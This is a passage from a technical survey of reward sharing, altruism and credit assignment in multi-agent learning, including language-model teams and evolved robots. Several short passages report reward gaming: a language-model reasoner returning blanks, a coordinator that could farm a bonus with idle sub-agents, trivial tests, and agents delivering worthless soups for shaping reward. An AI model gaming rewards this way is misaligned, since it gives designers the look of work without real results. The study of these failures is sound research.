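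Before the agents in one recorded Cleanup group shared rewards, three of them cleaned at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only after the apples had stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time and ate nothing, making it one of the most clearly altruistic agents in these experiments. Its base payoff was zero, and its training reward came entirely from its share of the reward the others got for eating apples.

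The amount of sharing needed depends on the agents' starting point. Willis and colleagues also trained agents that had previously learned each task only alone. These agents learned to cooperate even at a weight slightly below the estimated threshold, though more slowly. The starting point also mattered in the game with a bonus for joint help, where cooperation could persist once it was common but could not spread when it was rare. Reforming a selfish group may therefore require a higher *w* than training a new one.

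In the same test, agents trained at the estimated threshold did better than agents trained on team reward in both tasks. Guo and colleagues' best weight for Cleanup, 0.5, also agrees with the estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. In Harvest, however, 0.4 was enough for Willis and colleagues' agents, while Guo and colleagues' agents needed 0.75 or more. The two studies used different maps and training methods, so an estimated threshold holds for one version of a task and may be wrong for another.

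Even with fully shared rewards, agents in Harvest got in one another's way. Seven of them collected less in total than a single agent did alone. They would all have received more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

### When the payoffs of single acts mislead

The third task that Willis and colleagues studied, Externality Mushrooms, did not need reward sharing, although its payoffs suggest that it would. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one loses 0.6 and gives the other four a total of 1.6. Based on these payoffs, agents should prefer green only if *w* is above 0.375.

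Yet the group's total fell slightly as sharing (*w*) increased. When an agent eats a mushroom, more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms loses a little now but gains later, when the others eat the green ones that grow. Over a whole episode, eating green mushrooms was in the agent's own interest, so by this report's definitions it was mutual benefit rather than altruism.

Agents that trained in a group of five from the start did not discover this, because the gain came many steps after the choice. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. The agents that found the better strategy had started alone and gained companions one at a time. A green mushroom is worth 2 to a lone agent and a red one is worth 1, so these agents already preferred green when the others arrived. A designer who saw only the group that ate red mushrooms could have mistaken its failure to learn for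 a conflict of interest. In other tasks too, some of the benefit of sharing reward may come from overcoming a failure to learn. In Guo and colleagues' version of the mushroom task, for example, the return rose from 232 under individual reward to 415 at *w* = 0.5.

### Rewarding a ratio

Guo and colleagues also tested *social value orientation*, which gives each agent a target for how reward should be divided. The target is an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 45° everyone should get the same, and at 90° the others should get everything. An agent trains on its own payoff minus a penalty, which grows with the difference between the actual angle and the target. These are the returns:

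| Task | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0.02 | 0.06 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |
| Harvest (open map) | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |

The angle resembles a sharing weight, but at 45° agents avoid the penalty whenever their rewards are equal, even if they are all badly off. This probably explains why a target of 45° didn't help in the open version of Harvest, where the agents could strip the map of apples together and still have equal rewards. A sharing weight doesn't have this weakness, because every apple that another agent eats adds to an agent's training reward.

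At the other end of the scale, 0° is harsher than individual reward, although the researchers call it "individualistic". Its target is for the others to receive nothing, so an agent is penalized when they do well. In Coop Mining, the return was 210 at 0° and 446 under individual reward. In the mushroom task, the returns were 6 and 232, respectively.

All nine tasks had their highest return at 90°, but more self-denial did not always help. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a 90° target collected 255 apples and left about 38 on the map, while agents under team reward collected 420 and left 24. Guo and colleagues explain that agents with the 90° target sometimes refuse to pick apples so that others can have them. If the others refuse too, nobody picks the apples.

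### Changing the weight during training

OpenAI Five, the system that made sharing weights widely known, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five compete. In April 2019 it became the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esports game, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). Irpan (2018), in a blog post about an earlier version, had expected the five players to need a way to communicate, but each network chose its actions separately. Only a parameter called "team spirit" directly encouraged teamwork, by setting how much the team's reward counted for each agent.

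The developers changed team spirit gradually during training to balance individual skill against team strategy. Schossau and colleagues object that somebody has to fit such a schedule to each new problem, and that it may fail completely if the problem changes at the wrong time. The victory is also weak evidence about altruism, because teammates in Dota 2 win or lose together, so a player who gives something up for the team still shares in the win.

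Parameters that mix an agent's own reward with its team's average are easy to misread. Suppose half of an agent's training reward is its own payoff and half is the average payoff of its five-member team. The agent's own payoff then counts for 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each teammate's for 0.1, so *w* is one sixth, not the one half that the mixture suggests. In the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that would be too low to sustain helping. To reach a *w* of 0.44, the team average must make up 80% of the mixture.

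### Rewarding the weakest member

Under team reward, it doesn't matter which member earns a payoff. Schossau and colleagues compared scoring a team by its average harvest with scoring it by the lowest or highest harvest of any single member. Suppose four agents gather 20, 30, 40 and 50 pieces of food, and the richest gives one piece to the poorest. The average stays at 35, the minimum rises from 20 to 21, and the maximum falls from 50 to 49. Agents in the experiment could give each other food, so the scores gave them different incentives to share or hoard.

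The evolved agents had 100 steps to forage on a 16-by-16 grid, while the learning agents had 50 steps on an 8-by-8 grid. The researchers ran every combination of score and method 40 times. Charts in an earlier version of the paper, *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2022), show average harvests of no more than about 150 pieces per group for evolved agents and about 50 for learners.

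Among the evolved agents, groups of four clones did best when the researchers scored them by the average or the minimum. The two scores led to similar amounts of food, with no statistically significant difference, but clones scored by the minimum ended up with nearly equal shares, while those scored by the average shared it less equally. Under the maximum, one agent typically had a disproportionately large share, perhaps because the others kept out of its way or gave it their food.

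Groups of randomly chosen agents collected less than the best clones. In a random group, the score also depends on an agent's three partners, who may be poor foragers, so it is a less reliable measure of which agents are worth copying. Schossau and colleagues call selection among clones "group-level selection" and selection among random groups "inclusive fitness". A biologist could reasonably object to the labels, since clones have the highest possible relatedness and are the simplest case for inclusive fitness theory.

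The Q-learning agents produced the same ranking for equality, which was highest under the minimum and lowest under the maximum. Under all three scores, a single policy that controlled all four agents collected more food than four separate policies did. The single policy chose among 256 combinations of moves at each step. It is effectively one agent, so no member has interests of its own. With this central control, the average and the minimum again outperformed the maximum.

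The minimum also produced a more equal division and better group performance in a second task, crossing an intersection. But neither result is strong evidence of altruism. The foraging task requires no explicit cooperation, and the researchers measured how evenly the agents shared the food, not what any of them gave up. The minimum is also an extreme form of sharing, because any agent that is not the weakest gets no training reward for gathering more food itself and full reward for what the weakest gathers.

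### Adding logarithms instead of payoffs

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between maximizing the sum of the agents' rewards and maximizing the minimum. They object that maximizing the sum can demand extreme sacrifices. By that standard, a healthy person should give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. The agent in Cleanup that cleaned full time and ate nothing is a milder example.

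Under their reward, an agent trains on the logarithm of its own expected total payoff plus *α* times the sum of the others' logarithms. A payoff increase from 10 to 20 then counts as much as one from 100 to 200, so an extra unit of payoff counts more when it goes to an agent that has little. The equivalent sharing weight *w* is *α* times the agent's own payoff divided by the other agent's. With *α* = 0.5, an agent that earns twice as much as its partner has a *w* of 1 and the partner has a *w* of 0.25, so the richer agent has more reason to help.

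Xu and colleagues calculate how large *α* must be for mutual help to be stable. Let *R* be a player's payoff when both help, *T* the payoff of a defector whose partner helps, and *S* the payoff of a helper whose partner defects. No player gains by abandoning a helpful partner if

*α* > (log *T* − log *R*) / (log *R* − log *S*)

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so a designer who uses them may have to add a constant to every payoff, and the size of that constant changes how much altruism the agents need. Adding 2 to every payoff in the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 gives *R* = 4, *T* = 5 and *S* = 1, and the threshold is 0.16. Adding 10 instead raises the threshold to 0.28, although the players face the same choices. With ordinary sums, the threshold is one third whatever the constant.

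The condition also covers only pairs that already cooperate. In the version with 2 added, helping a defecting partner benefits a player only if *α* exceeds 0.76. When *α* is between 0.16 and 0.76, two helpers will keep helping and two defectors will keep defecting, so the outcome depends on how the agents behave when training begins.

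## Free-riding when a whole team receives one reward

Although no member gains by defecting under team reward, members may still contribute little. An agent learns to help only if it can detect that helping raises its reward, which is harder when the reward also depends on everything its teammates do. Guo and colleagues suggested that this is why their Cleanup agents did worse under full sharing than at *w* = 0.5. Researchers call working out each agent's contribution to a shared result *credit assignment*.

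### How teammates obscure an agent's effect

Suppose each of *n* agents can help once per episode, and each act of help adds *b* − *c* = 2 to the team's total. Consider one agent whose teammates each help independently with probability 1/2. Each teammate contributes either 2 or 0, with a variance of 1. Variances of independent contributions add, so the *n* − 1 teammates together give the total a variance of *n* − 1. In a team of ten, the teammates' choices therefore give the total a standard deviation of 3, while the agent can change it by only 2.

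The agent can average out this variation by comparing episodes in which it helped with episodes in which it did not. After *N* episodes, half of each kind, the estimated difference has a typical error of 2√((*n* − 1)/*N*). For the true difference of 2 to be twice that error, the agent needs

*N* = 4(*n* − 1)

| Team size | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical variation caused by teammates** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9.9 |
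| **Episodes needed** | 4 | 16 | 36 | 396 |

Using the team's average instead of its sum makes no difference, because averaging shrinks the agent's effect and the variation by the same factor. If teammates' contributions rise and fall together, the variance can grow with the square of the team's size, and the agent needs even more episodes.

An agent that rarely helps is slower to learn that it should help more, because it has few examples of helping to learn from. In a team of ten, an agent that helps in only 10% of episodes needs about 100 episodes to learn this, compared with 36 for an agent that helps in half of them. Learning is faster when teammates help consistently, because their contributions vary less. If each teammate helps 90% of the time, an agent that helps half the time needs only 13 episodes.

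Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for the worst case. The number of examples an algorithm needs to learn from a global reward alone grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With local rewards, some algorithms need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies it by about 3 instead of 100. In a social dilemma, though, the obvious local reward is the agent's own base payoff, and agents that train on it learn to defect. A remedy for lazy agents has to reduce the noise while still counting the agent's effect on others.

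### Lazy agents and defectors

A *lazy agent* contributes little because the team reward carries too little information about its own actions, while a defector does so because it has learned that it gains by taking without giving. In a dilemma, either would lower its base payoff by helping, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their contributions or their payoffs.

A lazy agent would get more training reward by helping but hasn't learned to, while a defector would get less. To tell them apart, an experimenter can override the agent's choice, make it help in a random half of the episodes, and compare its average training reward with and without helping. The reward is as noisy for the experimenter as for the agent, so the test may take hundreds of episodes for a large team. With more training, a lazy agent may eventually start helping, while a defector has no reason to.

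Some agents that stay idle under team reward are not free-riding. In Willis and colleagues' crowded version of Harvest, one agent alone collected more than seven did together, so staying idle can be the most useful thing an agent does.

### Difference rewards

The most direct remedy is a *difference reward*, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without the agent:

difference reward = *G* − *G* without the agent

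Here *G* is the team's total, and "without the agent" can mean removing the agent or replacing its action with a default, such as not helping. Suppose five of an agent's nine teammates help. The total is 12 if the agent helps and 10 if it doesn't, so subtracting the total without its help leaves a reward of 2 or 0. If seven teammates help, the totals are 16 and 14, and the reward is still 2 or 0. Because the reward no longer varies with the number of teammates who help, the effect of helping can be measured from one episode in which the agent helps and one in which it doesn't.

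The subtraction doesn't change the agent's incentive, because the subtracted term depends only on what the other agents do. When the agent switches from not helping to helping, *G* rises by 2 and the subtracted term stays the same, so the difference reward also rises by 2. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that a designer can subtract any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions.

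*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls the difference reward "wonderful life utility" and separates two properties that a good reward needs. A reward is *factored* if whatever raises it also benefits the whole system, and it has high *learnability* if an algorithm can easily learn to increase it. Team reward is factored but hard to learn from in a large team. Individual reward is easier to learn from, but it isn't factored in a social dilemma. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that difference rewards help because they reduce the noise from other agents while keeping the agent's own effect the same size.

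The calculation is harder in a task like Cleanup. If one agent had not cleaned, apples would have grown elsewhere or not at all, and the others would have moved differently, so the designer may have to simulate the episode again for each agent.

Difference rewards also don't coordinate the agents. Suppose apples worth 10 grow if at least one of two agents cleans, and each agent that cleans loses 1. If both clean, the team's total is 8, and it would be 9 if one stopped. Each agent's difference reward is −1, so both learn to stop. No apples then grow, and each could earn a difference reward of 9 by starting again. Team reward gives the agents the same conflicting incentives, but with more noise.

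### Counterfactual baselines and value decomposition

In the late 2010s, researchers built similar corrections into the learning algorithms. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) summarizes the two main approaches, both of which still optimize a shared team reward.

COMA, a method from 2018, uses a *counterfactual baseline*. It trains an additional network, called a critic, to predict the team's reward from all agents' actions. For each agent, the algorithm holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the critic's predictions over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. The agent's score is the prediction for the action it took minus this average. If five of nine teammates help and the agent helps half the time, the critic predicts 12 when the agent helps and 10 when it doesn't, for an average of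 11. Helping therefore scores +1 and not helping scores −1. This method requires no second simulation, but the scores are only as accurate as the critic.

*Value decomposition* instead splits the team's predicted reward into one part per agent. In the simplest version, VDN (2018), the parts add up to the team's prediction, and each agent chooses the action that makes its own part largest. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's part never lowers the team's prediction. Neither can exactly represent the example with two cleaners, because cleaning is worth doing only if the other agent doesn't clean.

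*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes the same objection for language models, where the effect of a message depends heavily on context. It describes counterfactual credit as desirable for preventing free-riding, but says that estimating it in the obvious way takes too much computation when each attempt requires generating long texts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes newer substitutes. In one, a language model reads the whole interaction and assesses what each agent contributed. In another, the model writes the function that assigns credit.

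### A language model that left the work to its partner

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a lazy agent in a two-agent team that solved mathematics problems. A planner proposed steps and monitored progress, while a reasoner did the calculations. The same network played both roles, with different instructions for each. Training rewarded only a correct final answer, and the algorithm gave every turn equal credit.

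The reasoner increasingly returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each role's influence, the researchers blocked the model from attending to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both roles had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems dropped from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies brought it only to 75.6%.

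The researchers trace part of the problem to the formula that training optimizes. The algorithm was a version of GRPO, which has a model attempt a problem several times and strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. To avoid favouring long exchanges, this version divided each attempt's effect by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts share the same opening and both reach the correct answer, one after two turns and the other after six. The choice that led to the shorter exchange gets a weight of 1/2 and the other 1/6, so training strengthens the choice that led to the shorter exchange three times as much. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy reasoner had fewer turns, so the formula favoured them.

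Zhang and colleagues add that when both answers are wrong, training penalizes the shorter exchange less. Their formula implies the opposite, because the shorter exchange's larger weight also makes its penalty larger. The bias towards short exchanges therefore comes from the successful attempts.

Their remedy has three parts. They removed the division by the number of turns. They added credit for influence, estimated by how much removing a message changes the probability of the next one, and averaged over messages with similar content so that the estimate depends less on wording. They also let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded a restart if discarding that work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

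| Model size | Single agent | Original team | Corrected team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The original team did worse than one agent working alone, and the corrected team did better. All three changes contributed. On the four benchmarks used to test removing each change, the 7-billion-parameter team averaged 50.0 with all three, 47.2 without restarts, 45.0 with the division by turns put back, and 43.6 without the credit for influence.

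Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading message can change a partner's next step as much as a useful one. The researchers limited this risk by giving the influence credit a weight of 0.1 alongside the reward for correct answers. The case also clearly shows laziness without defection. The reasoner could not gain at the planner's expense, because both roles received the same reward and ran on the same model weights.

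### Training only the coordinator, or adding local rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a separate survey of language-model teams, lists free-riding among the recurring failures under a shared reward. Long tasks make it worse. If a team takes 1,500 steps and receives one number at the end, it is hard to tell from that number how much any single step contributed. A message pointing out why a plan will fail may decide the outcome, but uniform credit gives it the same weight as routine conversation. Among the survey's 84 works, only one method explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

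Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, avoids part of the problem by training only the coordinator, which can start up to 100 sub-agents. The sub-agents' networks stay fixed. According to Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, the developers gave ambiguous credit and unstable training as their reasons. The coordinator's reward is

task result + λ₁ × (reward for parallel work) + λ₂ × (reward for sub-agents that finish)

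The developers reduce both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training. Otherwise, as Zhang's survey explains, a coordinator could collect the bonus for parallel work by starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. Sub-agents that don't learn can neither become lazy nor learn to help one another, so success with this design is no evidence that team reward sustains altruism among agents that are all learning.

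Other designers keep every agent learning and add a local reward for each role. In *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. Both receive a team reward equal to the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder also receives the pass rate of its own code, and the tester receives the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. The tester's local reward discourages faulty tests, but a test that every program passes would earn it in full. Only the team reward gives the tester a reason to write tests that help the coder find mistakes.

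Zhao and colleagues' teams, which used a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each role, reached 96% accuracy on a path-planning task and 98% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A single trained agent of the same size reached 47% and 14%. Teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models did as well on path planning but reached no more than 11.5% on Sokoban. The local rewards can't explain the teams' advantage, since the single agents trained with the same role-specific rewards. Changing how the algorithm compares attempts was important for some tasks. At each turn, an agent produced four alternatives from the same situation, and the algorithm compared them only with one another. On Sokoban, teams of the larger models scored 30% with ordinary GRPO and at least 96% with this method. Comparing actions taken in the same situation removes the variation caused by teammates' earlier choices, which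 is part of what a difference reward does.

### When one team reward is enough

Despite these failures, some teams may not need individual credit. According to Zarov and colleagues, studies from 2020 and 2022 found that PPO, a common policy-gradient method, performed as well with only the team reward as methods designed for credit assignment. Both studies included battles from the video game StarCraft II, where one network typically controls all the units on a side.

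Parameter sharing can remove the disadvantage of large teams. Suppose ten copies of a network each help half the time, and the team's reward averages 10. If seven copies help in one episode, the reward is 14, which is above average, so the algorithm makes that episode's actions more likely. Seven of the ten actions were helping, so the shared network moves towards helping. If only three copies help, the reward is 6, which is below average, so the algorithm makes that episode's actions less likely. Seven of the ten actions were not helping, so the network again moves towards helping.

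The three agents that did nothing in the good episode would have become less helpful if each agent had its own network. When the agents share a network, the correct updates outweigh the mistaken ones, and in this example the number of episodes needed no longer grows with team size. Agents sharing a network would still learn to defect under individual reward, so the benefit comes from combining shared weights with team reward.

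The argument applies only if the agents are interchangeable. The planner and reasoner in Zhang and colleagues' study shared weights but had different instructions, so the network could learn to contribute a lot in one role and little in the other. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a related source of instability, which arises when an algorithm compares every agent's reward with the same overall average. A specialist that joins only the hardest tasks would usually score below that average, so training would discourage even its useful work.

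Team reward has nevertheless worked for agents with different roles. In 2026, Zarov and colleagues trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one shared reward, without estimating each agent's contribution, and average scores on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. All the agents shared weights, and the researchers added penalties for faulty tool use and for hiring too few specialists. The result shows that agents can improve without individual credit, but the researchers did not train a version with it to test whether scores would have risen more.

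### Whether individual credit still rewards helping

Individual credit could undermine altruism if it rewarded each agent only for its own output. A difference reward avoids this because it includes the agent's effect on everyone. In the two-player game, helping raises the difference reward by *b* − *c*, even though it lowers the helper's base payoff. If the default action is not helping, the difference reward leaves out any help the agent receives, so it corresponds to Hamilton's inclusive fitness with *r* = 1.

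Urgun and Gungor trained two chefs in Overcooked, a cooking game, on a map where a counter separates them, so one has to pass ingredients across for the other to put in the pot. The team earns a reward of 20 for each correct soup delivered, split equally between the chefs. Deliveries are rare early in training, so the designers added smaller rewards for visible achievements such as putting an ingredient in the pot.

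The team's average return was 65.6 when the two chefs shared these smaller rewards equally, but 0.4 when only the chef who performed the step received them. The total reward for each step was the same in both cases. A flaw in the smaller rewards may have contributed to the low return, because chefs also received them for picking up soups that did not match an order. When only the acting chef received the rewards, all 407 soups delivered in 150 test episodes were worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

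A second comparison used rewards that a language model had revised to remove this flaw. When the cook put an ingredient in the pot, the revised rewards gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier, and the team's average return was about 68. When the researchers gave all 6 to the cook, the average return fell to 0.4, and useful ingredients placed in the pot fell from 13.8 per episode to 2.1. A quarter of the credit was enough to keep the supplier working. The experiment had only two agents and five training runs per condition, but the return fell in every run.

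The supplier was probably lazy rather than a defector. It received half of the reward for every correct soup, so supplying ingredients would have benefited it if the cook had then finished and delivered the soup. For the same reason, its help was mutually beneficial rather than altruistic. An algorithm that trains every agent on the same team reward would not have this problem, because it wouldn't matter which agent received the credit.

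Some newer methods use the *Shapley value* to divide the team's result among agents. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines Shapley credit with a team reward and a check on whether each step was valid, and reports an average improvement of 14.05% over other multi-agent methods. That figure covers all three parts together, so it is weak evidence for the Shapley credit alone.

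In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley credit for language-model teams but report no experiments. They argue that it discourages free-riding and that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating a teammate's work. The second claim conflicts with a property of the Shapley value they also list, that equal contributors receive equal credit. In the example with two cleaners, the first to join adds 9 and the second adds −1, so if both clean, each receives the average, 4. If only one cleans, it receives 9 and the other 0. The second agent can therefore raise its credit from 0 to 4 by doing unnecessary cleaning, which lowers the team's total from 9 to 8. A difference reward would give it −1 for the same act.

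Shapley credit still rewards altruism in the simple game, where each act of help adds 2 regardless of what the others do. More precise credit supports altruism only if it measures an agent's effect on the whole team, because measuring only the agent's own payoff more precisely would help it learn to defect. The agents in Mintz and Fu's public goods game kept contributing at a loss because their learning was imprecise, and they would probably have stopped with a clearer measure of that loss.

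## Evolving agents by individual or by group success

When a designer copies the agents that get the most reward and drops the rest, defectors can invade as they do in a biological population. Their success depends on whether the designer selects individuals or whole teams, and on how similar the members of a team are. Many experiments change both at once, so it is hard to tell which change kept defectors out.

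### Clone teams and mixed teams

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied the genetic makeup of teams and the level of selection separately. They simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens towards a white wall. A neural network steered each robot, and a 256-bit genome set the strengths of the network's connections. Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times.

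Some teams consisted of ten clones, and others were mixed, with ten different genomes drawn from anywhere in the population, so teammates were no more alike than robots on different teams. For each kind of team, the researchers tried choosing the next generation's parents by the scores of individual robots and by the scores of whole teams.

In the task meant to require altruism, the arena held six small tokens and four large ones. A small token gave 1 point to the robot that moved it. A large token took at least two robots to move and gave 1 point to every member of the team, including those that had not helped. Waibel and colleagues call moving the large tokens altruistic because robots that left this work to others always outscored the teammates that did it. A robot sacrificed little of its own payoff by moving a large token. It earned 1 point from either kind, but for a large one it had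 to wait for a partner and line up with it.

Mixed teams under individual selection went mainly for the small tokens. In the other three combinations, the robots collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. Clone teams scored highest, with no significant difference between individual and team selection.

The game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 has the same pattern. Suppose each helper's benefit goes to its nine teammates. The table gives a helper's average advantage over a non-helper in the score that determines who leaves copies:

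| | Selecting individuals | Selecting teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixed teams of ten** | −1 | +0.2 |
| **Teams of ten clones** | +2 | +2 |

In a mixed team of ten, helping lowers an agent's own score by 1, and the help it receives does not depend on its own genes, so selection by individual score works against helpers. Selection by team average favors them, because each helper adds 2 to the team's total and so 0.2 to the average. In a team of clones, a helper's nine teammates also help, so each member scores 2, and it doesn't matter whether the designer selects by individual score or by team average.

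Individual selection can therefore sustain altruism among clones without rewarding or selecting the group. Team selection can sustain it among unrelated agents, but the advantage is only a tenth as large, and the other nine genomes also affect the score. Mixed teams of robots under team selection preferred the large tokens but scored no better overall than mixed teams under individual selection. In a task with only small tokens, mixed teams under team selection did worst of the four combinations. Waibel and colleagues explain that good genomes could end up in bad teams and bad genomes in good ones. Learners with a team reward face the same difficulty when their teammates' behaviour obscures their own contribution.

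A further experiment tested what happens when helping no longer earns a robot extra points. For 300 generations, each large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved it, and mixed teams under individual selection learned to prefer large tokens. Waibel and colleagues then gave 1 point to each of the ten team members instead. A large token was still worth 10 points to the team, but a robot now gained no more from it than from a small one. By generation 500, the robots preferred small tokens and the team's score had dropped. The researchers think some large tokens still reached the wall only because the robots' networks could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. The new scoring was only partly a team reward, because each robot still kept all the points from its small tokens.

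### Robots that could keep food or share it

The 2009 experiments compared only clones and unrelated robots. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the levels of relatedness in between. Groups of eight robots foraged for eight food items. A robot that brought one in could keep it for a payoff of *c*, or give it up so that the other seven split a payoff of *b* equally. One output of the robot's network determined this choice, so sharing evolved alongside foraging.

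The researchers set relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions. In a group of seven clones and one other robot, two randomly chosen members have a 75% chance of being clones of each other, so *r* is 0.75. Six clones and two robots that differ from them and from each other give an *r* of about 0.54, and three clones of one kind, three of another and two of a third give 0.25. The researchers also used unrelated groups and groups of eight clones, and combined these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of *c* to *b*. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations.

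At the start, robots gave away about half of the food they collected. When *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, this share rose to nearly all, and when *r* was smaller, it fell to nearly none. When the two were equal, the average share stayed near half, but the populations diverged. The variance between them was more than ten times as high as in the other cases, as one would expect if selection favoured neither choice.

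This is a stronger test than Rosseau and colleagues' experiments with artificial genes, in which the reward included genetic similarity. Here, a robot's chance of leaving copies depended only on the food it kept and the food that others gave it. The researchers call this sum inclusive fitness, although Hamilton's quantity counts help given instead of help received. Selfish variants could spread, and did whenever relatedness was too low. The robots also competed for places in the whole population rather than within their own group, which avoids the local competition that cancelled the benefit of helping in Taylor's model.

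The rule held even though Hamilton's derivation assumes slow selection and selection in the experiment was often strong. In one of the two combinations examined closely, 40% of mutations of typical size changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. But payoffs were additive by design, so the experiment cannot settle the dispute about bonuses for joint help. A later review, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, confuses the two studies. It attributes the quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule to the experiment with large and small tokens, but that confirmation came from the one with robots that could share food.

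*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar contrast between paired robots. Robots without memory evolved to help when their partner was always a clone. When partners were random, the robots evolved to avoid helping, so they helped less often than they would have by chance.

### Evolving the reward itself

Evolution acted directly on behaviour in the robot experiments. Wang and colleagues instead let agents learn their behaviour in Cleanup and Harvest, and evolved part of the reward they learned from. Each agent trained on its own payoff plus the output of a *reward network*, a neural network with two hidden units. The network's inputs were the recent payoffs of all five players, weighted so that an apple counted half as much after about 27 steps. A reward network that outputs a positive value when others eat has much the same effect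 as a sharing weight above zero, except that evolution sets the weight.

The researchers used population-based training, which periodically replaced less successful networks with altered copies of more successful ones. They compared these arrangements:

| Reward network | Groups of five | Success measure for reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
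| None | Similar agents together | None | No better |
| One for each agent | Random | Agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | Similar agents together | Agent's own return | High in both tasks |
| One shared by all five | Random | Group's total return | High in both tasks |

In every row, an agent's own return determined whether training copied its policy network. The agents in Harvest collected 400 apples, about as many as five agents collect by picking as fast as they can, so selection on individual return produced no restraint.

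Separate reward networks probably failed under random grouping because agents with selfish networks could exploit their teammates. An agent whose network rewards only its own apples eats while a teammate with a more generous network cleans, so the selfish network leaves more copies.

Grouping similar agents removed this advantage. In Cleanup, the system ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode, then grouped agents of similar rank, so cleaners worked with other cleaners and selfish agents with each other. This kind of assortment raises *r* in Hamilton's rule.

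However, it achieved nothing without reward networks, probably because agents trained only on their own payoff soon stop cleaning, which leaves no lasting differences to sort them by. A reward network changes only through copying and mutation, so a tendency to reward helping can last long enough for selection to act on it.

The ranking also depended on information that a designer may not have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents in these tasks do not normally signal honestly how cooperative they are. In Harvest, the system counted agents as cooperative if they had earned less than their group's average, so agents that were merely bad at finding apples would also count.

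Sharing a reward network removed the need for a signal. The researchers kept the reward networks in a separate population. For each episode, they drew one and gave it to all five players, each with its own policy network. Randomly formed groups then did as well as matched ones, and as well as Hughes and colleagues' agents, whose designers had built in an aversion to inequality.

The Price equation explains why. All five members of a group carry the same reward network, so it cannot vary within the group, and the within-group term is zero. A selfish reward network has no generous ones in its group to exploit. It trains all five players to leave the cleaning to others, so no apples grow and the group's return falls to zero. Only selection between groups remains, and it favours reward networks that get the river cleaned.

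The agents' protection against invasion therefore comes from the designer's rule for assigning reward networks. If one member could bring its own reward network, selection within groups would resume.

Wang and colleagues selected shared networks by group return and separate networks by individual return, but did not test the other two combinations. Waibel and colleagues' robot experiments suggest how those would turn out. When all members share a network, one member's return is a noisier measure of the group's average, so selection by individual return should favour the same networks, as it did in the clone teams. With separate networks, selection by group return should also favour helpful ones, but in a group of five the advantage would be only a fifth as large. Sharing the network may therefore have been the more important change, but nobody can confirm this from the existing results.

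A second open question is how fast the policy networks can be copied before selfish policies spread. Training copied the networks according to individual return, so copying alone would have spread policies that left the cleaning to others. Learning from the shared reward presumably corrected such policies faster than copying could spread them, but the researchers did not vary the speed of copying.

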